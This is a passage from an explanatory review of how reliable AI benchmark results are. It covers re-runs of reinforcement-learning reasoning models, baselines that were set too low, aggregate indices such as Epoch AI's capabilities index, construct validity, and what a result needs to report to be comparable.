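| OpenThinker | supervised fine-tuning | +18.2 | +18.7 |
| OpenThinker2 | supervised fine-tuning | +40.7 | +33.7 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is prone to overfitting, which improves results on familiar tests without improving the underlying ability. The two models that lost their whole gain, LIMR and Oat-Zero, started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose training data already included some AIME 2024 questions. Reinforcement learning may therefore have helped them recall questions from that earlier training. DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero started from other models and kept nearly all of their gains.

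The gains of stronger models in the later re-run also count against a general verdict that reinforcement learning doesn't help. Skywork-OR1-7B beat its starting model by 13.7 points on AIME 2024 and 12.2 on AIME 2025. AceReason-Nemotron-14B gained 9.5 points on AIME 2024 and 17.7 on AIME 2025, and its published scores were within 1.4 points of the re-run scores on both contests.

Supervised fine-tuning did well in the first re-run, but the comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven. OpenThinker and similar models learned from solutions written by R1, a far larger model. DeepSeek had trained its small models in the same way, so a team that applied reinforcement learning to one of them started from a model that had already learned from R1. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.3% on AIME 2024, about the same as OpenThinker2's 53.0%. OpenThinker2 did worse than the first OpenThinker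 on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, which Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute to the choice of its training data.

The number of attempts also changes the comparison. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR led its starting model by 9.0 points with one attempt per problem, but by only 0.2 points when one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. For s1.1-7B, a fine-tuned model, the lead grew from 5.7 to 13.5 points. Reinforcement learning seems to have made DeepScaleR more reliable on problems its starting model could already solve sometimes, whereas fine-tuning let s1.1-7B solve new problems.

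### Baselines that were too low

A paper can overstate the gain from training by underestimating the baseline, the model's score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, looked for this error in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. Without running any models, they compared each paper's baseline with the score published for the same model by its developer or by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Prabhu also worked on the Hochlehnert study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

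In most of the seven papers, the untrained model's baseline score was well below its scores elsewhere, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained one had elsewhere. Chandak and colleagues suspect ordinary testing faults, such as an unsuitable temperature, a short output limit, the wrong answer format or a poor extraction rule. If training mainly teaches a model to put its answer where the test software can extract it, the score rises even if the model's reasoning doesn't improve.

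One of the seven, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), reports that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the model before this training, and Tu and colleagues measured 66.7% on a test they call simply MATH. The gain is 37.6 points using the paper's own baseline, 21.9 using Hochlehnert and colleagues' and 6.9 using Tu and colleagues'.

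The best-known case is *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. According to Graphcore Research's short review of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, the model scored 49.4% before this training, against 64.3% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-run. If the trained models' scores are right, the higher baseline reduces the gains to 6.5 points for random rewards and 14.2 for correct ones. Random rewards then produce less than half the gain from correct rewards, instead of almost three quarters.

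A reader of the critique objected that 49% was believable for the untrained model, since Qwen's developers had reported only 55.4%. Chandak and colleagues replied that the two numbers were not comparable, because the 55.4% was for the full MATH test and *Spurious Rewards* had used MATH-500. They added that two other papers had measured 64.8% and 63.6% on MATH-500.

The correction was right, but nobody has shown that 64.3% is the only correct baseline. MATH-500 is a random sample of the full test, so a model's scores on the two should typically differ by about two points. The choice of problems alone is very unlikely to explain the nine-point gap between 55.4% and 64.3%. Differences in prompts or marking probably explain much of it.

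The same reader also pointed out that a better harness might raise the trained model's score too. Suppose a paper reports 50% before training and 70% after, and better answer extraction raises the first score to 65%. If the trained model already gave its answers in the right format, it stays at 70% and the real gain is 5 points. If it had the same extraction problems, it rises to 85% and the gain is still 20 points. Finding out which is true requires testing both models in the same harness. Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be better but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) wrongly describes their critique as an attempt to replicate the seven papers.

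Hochlehnert and colleagues used one evaluation harness to test other models before and after training. Three reinforcement-learning methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 12 to 15 points on MATH-500. These were not the same trained models, but their smaller gains suggest that roughly half of the 29.1-point gain reported for training with correct rewards came from the low baseline.

The Spurious Rewards team replied in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that baselines differ between papers because Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt, and that their findings held with several prompts. They also found that, without further training, meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt and beat the prompt that Hochlehnert and colleagues had used. This supports the critics' main argument, because a gain that meaningless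 text can produce is poor evidence that training has improved a model's reasoning.

Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by testing the untrained model with and without its chat template. The template lowered the starting score, and most of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only returned the model to its score without the template. The Spurious Rewards team has since released its trained models, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tested one of them on LiveMathBench, whose problems are newer than the model. It found a marginal improvement at most, compared with the large shift on MATH-500.

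The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* still reports gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points. It argues that a detail of the training algorithm strengthens behaviors the model already had, even when the rewards carry no information. That explanation could be correct even if the gains are smaller than reported.

Base models are especially hard to use as baselines because they only continue text. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) criticises the common assumption that a prompt is enough to make them reason. Chandak and colleagues recommend giving a base model a few solved examples, as Qwen's developers did. They concede that comparing the result with a trained model that saw no examples isn't quite fair, but argue that training should at least beat prompting with examples, which requires no training.

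Weak baselines are a problem in other fields too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solved certain differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. Of these papers, 60 understated how well the standard methods performed.

### Larger models, code and logic

Most of this evidence concerns open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on tests with 30 or 40 problems. Published scores for larger models have held up better. DeepSeek's published AIME 2024 scores for four models, including two with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were within 2.3 points of the scores Sun and colleagues measured. When Tu and colleagues re-ran DAPO-Qwen-32B on AIME 2024, it scored 51.6%, slightly above its published 50.0%.

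Size is not the only reason. The published scores of DAPO-Qwen-32B and AceReason-Nemotron-14B were averages of 32 and 64 attempts, respectively. But Polaris-7B's published 72.6% was also an average of 32 attempts, and it fell to 66.5% in the re-run. Published scores can also be too low. On AMC 2023, Polaris-7B's was 89.0%, and the re-run gave 93.6%.

Outsiders can repeat tests of the leading commercial models, but they can't repeat the training experiments because companies don't release the versions from before and after each training step. The independent GPQA Diamond results that agree with developers' figures are therefore good evidence for those scores, but they can't show how much a particular training method contributed.

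Small models were still unstable in 2026. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), three seeds gave Qwen3-1.7B scores of 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1% on HMMT 2025, although each score averaged eight attempts per problem. Over four contests together, the three averages were only 1.3 points apart. A method that improves the average over several contests is therefore more convincing than one that shines on a single contest. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a newer family of training methods, treats the fragility of such scores as well documented. It asks for four checks on any claimed gain:

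- a comparison with training on random or empty information
- equal computing budgets
- results on both older and newer tests
- a repeat with models from outside the Qwen family

Evidence for code comes mostly from the repeated runs of coding agents and the tests of different scaffolds on SWE-bench. Rerunning an agent or changing its scaffold can change the order of models. Tests of agents that use other software tools can be even less stable. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one agent 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench with the same settings, and its scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of the variation came from the marking, because a language model wrote new criteria for each task in every run.

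Many agent results are also hard to reproduce because the papers leave out necessary details. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi, 2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models or fully identified the software environment. Moghadasi did all the scoring alone in one pass, so the exact averages are uncertain.

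Re-runs provide the least evidence about logic benchmarks. Hochlehnert, Sun, Tu and their colleagues re-ran models on mathematics and science questions, but none of them included a deduction test such as FOLIO or ZebraLogic. It is unknown whether published gains on those tests would appear again in a re-run.

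## Putting results from different benchmarks on one scale

Re-running models is the surest way to compare them, but nobody can run every model on every benchmark, and developers report results on few of the same benchmarks. Some evaluators therefore test many models under one protocol, and some average the results into an index. Others link benchmarks statistically, using models that have scores on several of them.

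### One protocol for every model

Stanford's HELM was an early attempt to test all models the same way. Its paper, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, argues that evaluators should control how they adapt a model to a test and give every model the same tests as far as possible. Epoch AI follows this approach for several benchmarks, MathArena for new mathematics contests, and Artificial Analysis for a changing set of tests.

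A common protocol removes the differences between testers but makes every score depend on one team's choices. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their rankings with HELM's. Each team tested every model the same way, but HELM put solved examples in its prompts and Desai and colleagues did not. On ten benchmarks the rankings agreed fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. On four others, where the model's free-form answer has to match a label exactly, the correlation was 0.25. These figures are rough because the comparison covers just three models, but they suggest that two consistent protocols can rank the same models differently.

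A shared protocol can also underrate a model that needs special settings, as happened to OpenAI's models in a common scaffold. To avoid this, OLMES tests base models in two formats and keeps the higher score. Artificial Analysis lists the reasoning effort next to each model's name. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 on the firm's index at "max" effort, and GPT-5.5 scored 55 at "xhigh" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Because "max" and "xhigh" don't stand for equal amounts of computing, the firm also publishes the average cost, time and number of output tokens per task.

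Testing everything in one place takes a lot of compute. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on H200 GPUs, even though they used at most 1,000 items per benchmark and left out tasks that take more than one turn, which rules out coding agents. Independent results can also lag behind a model's release. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, for example, its index leaves out a model until it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. A strong new model may score above 90% on easier benchmarks, so it isn't included until it has enough results on harder ones.

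### Averages and their weights

An average turns several scores into one number, but its weights can decide which model comes first. Suppose two models take three tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Logic | Average, equal weights | Average, code counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 50% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| B | 70% | 65% | 62% | 65.7% | 65.5% |

Model A leads if all tests have equal weight, and Model B leads if code counts twice. The choice of tests matters as much as the weights. If the evaluator replaces the mathematics test with an easier one, on which A scores 97% and B 92%, B leads overall by 73.0% to 69.0%. A still scores higher in mathematics, but a test on which all models score about the same has little effect on the ranking, whatever its assigned weight.

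Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids this problem, but the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. A ranks first in mathematics and second in the other two tests, so its average rank is 1.67, while B's is 1.33. If two weaker models are added that score 80% and 75% in mathematics and 40% or less in the other tests, B falls to fourth in mathematics and its average rank becomes 2.00. A's stays at 1.67, so A now leads, although neither model's scores have changed.

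Developers can exploit the way an index combines its tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the tests as voters and the models as candidates, and examines which tests a developer would have to train on to move its model up. If the model that wins the most tests comes first, model A's developer only needs to gain a little over five points in code. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) raises a related concern, that one poor result can ruin the average of an otherwise good model.

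Artificial Analysis publishes one of the best-known averages of benchmark scores. Version 5.0.1, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, shows that a total can hide large differences between categories. Mistral Large 4 has 26.0 points overall, but 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. A model with 20 points in every category would rank below it but be the better choice for scientific work.

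The index's nine tests no longer include AIME, GPQA Diamond or LiveCodeBench, which developers used to compare reasoning models in 2025. Replacing old tests keeps the index useful for new models, but readers can't compare values from versions with different tests. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index. According to the company's *AI Trends*, this index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing.

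### Linking two tests through a third model

Schools use item response theory to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index assumes that a model's score depends on its ability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and the benchmark's slope *α*:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50% on it. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and one whose ability is two units above should score 88%.

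Suppose model A has taken only test X and model B only test Y, but model M has taken both. Both tests have a slope of 1.

| Model | Test X | Test Y | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 50% | 73% | 0 |
| A | 73% | not run | 1 |
| B | not run | 88% | 1 |

The scale has no natural zero, so M's ability can be set to 0. M scores 50% on X, which puts X's difficulty at 0, and 73% on Y, which puts Y's difficulty at −1. A scores 73% on X, which puts its ability at 1. B scores 88% on Y, which puts its ability two units above Y's difficulty, also at 1. Models A and B are therefore equally able, although B's score is 15 points higher.

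This conclusion depends on M's scores. Suppose M had seen some of Y's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 50% there. Y's true difficulty is then 0, not −1, and B's ability is 2. B is a full unit better than A, but M's contaminated score made the two look equal. The same error would occur if a better scaffold or more attempts had raised M's score on Y.

Using more linking models makes the result less sensitive to any one of them. If ten models link the tests and only M's result is off by one unit, the estimate of Y's difficulty moves by about 0.1 units. Adding linking models doesn't help if most of them have seen Y's questions and B has not. But if B has gained as much from exposure as the others, the errors cancel and the link is correct.

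The ranking also depends on the slope. If Y's slope were 2, M's 73% would put Y's difficulty at −0.5, and B's 88% would put B's ability at 0.5, below A's. One linking model isn't enough to estimate the slope, so the method needs results on each test from several models of different ability. Slopes differ widely in practice. In Epoch AI's current estimates, WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

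### How well the Epoch Capabilities Index fits

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, then searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

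The formula explained about 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. It therefore gives a good idea of a model's general level but can't predict a single score precisely. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted just as well as the S-shaped curve, so the data don't show which shape is right.

GPT-5 came first with an ability of 2.65, ahead of o3 and Grok 4 with 2.51 each. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that gap corresponds to a score difference of at most 3.5 percentage points. The newer version of the index includes uncertainty ranges and uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (90% range 142.6 to 147.3) and o3 at 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). The ranges overlap, so there is some doubt about which of the two is ahead.

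These ranges don't cover every source of error. Epoch AI ran only five of the paper's benchmarks itself, and the other results came from outside sources that often used different scaffolds for different models. When a model had results from several settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest, which favours models that people have tested more often. They also warn that the estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would also make it count twice, without adding any questions.

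Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers tune their models to well-known tests. They estimated abilities once from benchmarks that leading developers had reported results on, and once from benchmarks that none of them had. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress at the rate they measured. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison used only 19 benchmarks and could easily have missed a real effect. Epoch AI acknowledges some evidence that models with downloadable weights are tuned to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make them look closer to commercial models than they are.

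By late 2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model's value can shift when new results for other models come in, so a quoted value needs a date. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the original paper, and two of its researchers helped write it. Epoch AI has full rights over the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can check the calculation.

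### Do mathematics, code and logic measure one ability?

A single ability score makes sense only if models that are good at one kind of test are usually good at the others. The largest exceptions in Ho and colleagues' data are grouped by company. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

Epoch AI now calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude are better at software than their general index suggests. Claude's shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics indices of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general indices. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales both domain indices to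 rise at the same pace as the general index, so they can't show whether models are improving faster in mathematics or in software.

Desai and colleagues looked for separate abilities in models' answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them twice, once assuming that each model had a single ability across both benchmarks and once assuming that it had a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy as the chance that a correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a wrong one. Assuming separate abilities raised this chance by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning tests and by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge test. By this measure, a reasoning test and a knowledge test looked no more different than two reasoning tests.

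The correlation between benchmark scores is weaker evidence for a single ability than it seems. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a very large model beats a very small one at almost everything. Arithmetic and spelling are different skills, but scores on them would also be closely related in a group of children aged 6 to 16, because older children tend to be better at both. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. Differences between skills matter more among leading models, which are all about equally strong.

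Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found much less agreement between benchmarks. They ranked 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. Two benchmarks typically put about 76% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Even the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, put only about 78% of pairs in the same order.

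They then fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training questions before testing it. Agreement rose to 88% on average and to 92% between the two mathematics tests. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from differences in preparation rather than in skill. A single factor explained 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% after. But the 24 benchmarks include no programming test and no deduction test such as FOLIO, so the study can't show whether code and logic depend on the same factor.

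Epoch AI's data don't fill the gap for logic either, because the benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' paper include BIG-Bench Hard but not ReClor, LogiQA, FOLIO or ZebraLogic. Estimating several abilities for each model would be more realistic, but it requires more data. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities and adds estimates for groups of people. Four of its ten fitting runs converged on a second solution, which changed the dates when models were predicted to overtake human experts by months or years.

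### Whether a test measures what its name promises

Even if two tests rank models in the same order, they may not measure what their makers intended. Social scientists call the match between a test and what it is supposed to measure construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5%.

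About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. They also give a little-known benchmark as much weight as GSM8K, so they are a better guide to how researchers build benchmarks than to the tests in developers' announcements.

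AIME problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy without a calculator. Bean and colleagues point out that success on such problems wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. A high AIME score is evidence that a model is good at AIME-style problems, but "mathematical reasoning" covers much more. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the skill precisely, sample questions that represent it, and check whether other demands, such as a strict output format, affect the score. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required a structured format such as JSON.

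Correlations can help find tests with misleading names. In BBQ, a test of social bias, one question is whether Maria or John is strong, given only that they go to the gym together, and the right answer is that the question can't be answered. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by accuracy on BBQ gave an order more like those from reasoning tests than those from other bias tests. A model may get the question wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

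Two tests can also rank models alike because they share a marking method. Desai and colleagues found that, among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. Most of this effect came from tests marked by a language model. Multiple-choice tests and tests with exact answers were harder to tell apart, so there is less reason to expect a large format effect between LogiQA and GSM8K.

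### Are rankings more trustworthy than scores?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that readers should trust the order of models more than their scores. His essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, draws on the history of image recognition, where accuracy changed a lot from one set of images to another but the order of the models mostly stayed the same. Researchers built ImageNot, a noisy dataset designed to be as different as possible from ImageNet, the leading benchmark. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

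Rankings are more stable because they stay the same when a change affects all models equally, such as harder questions that lower every score by ten points. The image models were also equally prepared, since researchers trained them all on the same data. Language models are trained on very different data, and Hardt accepts that this threatens their rankings. As in his study with Zhang and Dominguez-Olmedo, he recommends fine-tuning all models equally before the test, although this doesn't measure how a finished product performs.

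Hardt also notes that a combined ranking is more sensitive to irrelevant changes, such as adding the two weak models in the example above, when its tests are more varied. His argument therefore applies best to equally prepared models compared on a single test, with score gaps larger than chance would explain.

A ranking is also not enough for some decisions. If a developer's safety framework sets a capability threshold, the developer can't tell whether a model has reached it just from knowing that the model ranks first. A buyer may prefer a cheaper model in fifth place if it is only one point behind the leader. Such readers need scores, with enough detail to interpret them.

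### What a comparable result has to state

Every Eval Ever, a shared database by Batzner and colleagues, gives evaluators a standard format for recording how they got their results. Each record describes who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, which settings they chose, and what the score means. A second file can hold the prompt, response and mark for every item. The format accepts incomplete records because requiring complete ones would exclude most existing results.

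Responses to individual items can reveal errors that an average hides. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on 14 HELM tests and compared the results item by item with HELM's published records. On a synthetic reasoning test, the model Pythia had zero points in the published record because all its responses were empty. In the new run it wrote answers, and a few were correct. On another test, the two runs followed the same procedure but used different items, because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows from which the harness picked them.

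In an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra goes further and calls for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". He wants evaluators to publish, with each score, the faults reviewers found in the benchmark, any requirements that appear only in the hidden tests, and the checks for leaked questions. He also wants a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. He would apply the same rule to companies' private tests. OpenAI, for example, reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal programming benchmark without describing the tasks or how it had checked them. Publishing the tasks would expose them to future training, but OpenAI could describe its checks without releasing the tasks.

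These proposals and the errors found in re-runs suggest what researchers need to report with a result before others can compare it with their own.

| Part of the result | What to state |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | version, subset or date window, number of items, any items left out |
| Model | exact version, provider, serving software, any compression |
| Prompt | full text, solved examples, system message, chat template |
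| Generation | temperature, top-p, reasoning effort, token limit |
| Tools | scaffold and its version, web access, time and memory limits |
| Marking | extraction rule, checker or marking model, treatment of failed and unfinished responses |
| Attempts | number per item and how they were combined |
| Uncertainty | standard error, and whether it covers the choice of items |
| Exposure | date the training data ends, checks for leaked questions, known faulty items |
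| Origin | who ran the test, when, and at what cost |
| Individual results | prompt, response and mark for each item |

Few published results come close. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often the records in their database include certain details, giving equal weight to each of the 31 formats the records came from.

| Detail | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark | 96% |
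| Name of the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Platform that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Token limit | 23% |

The database has grown quickly, to about 230,000 results according to IBM Research. The team estimates that reproducing them would cost up to $370,000, even without agents, reasoning models or repeated runs. But volunteers can convert results from papers and leaderboards themselves, so the database's size is weak evidence that developers have adopted the format.

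Developers have started to disclose some of the problems with their scores. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-bench Pro score, and Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra objects that both companies still include the affected scores in their main results.
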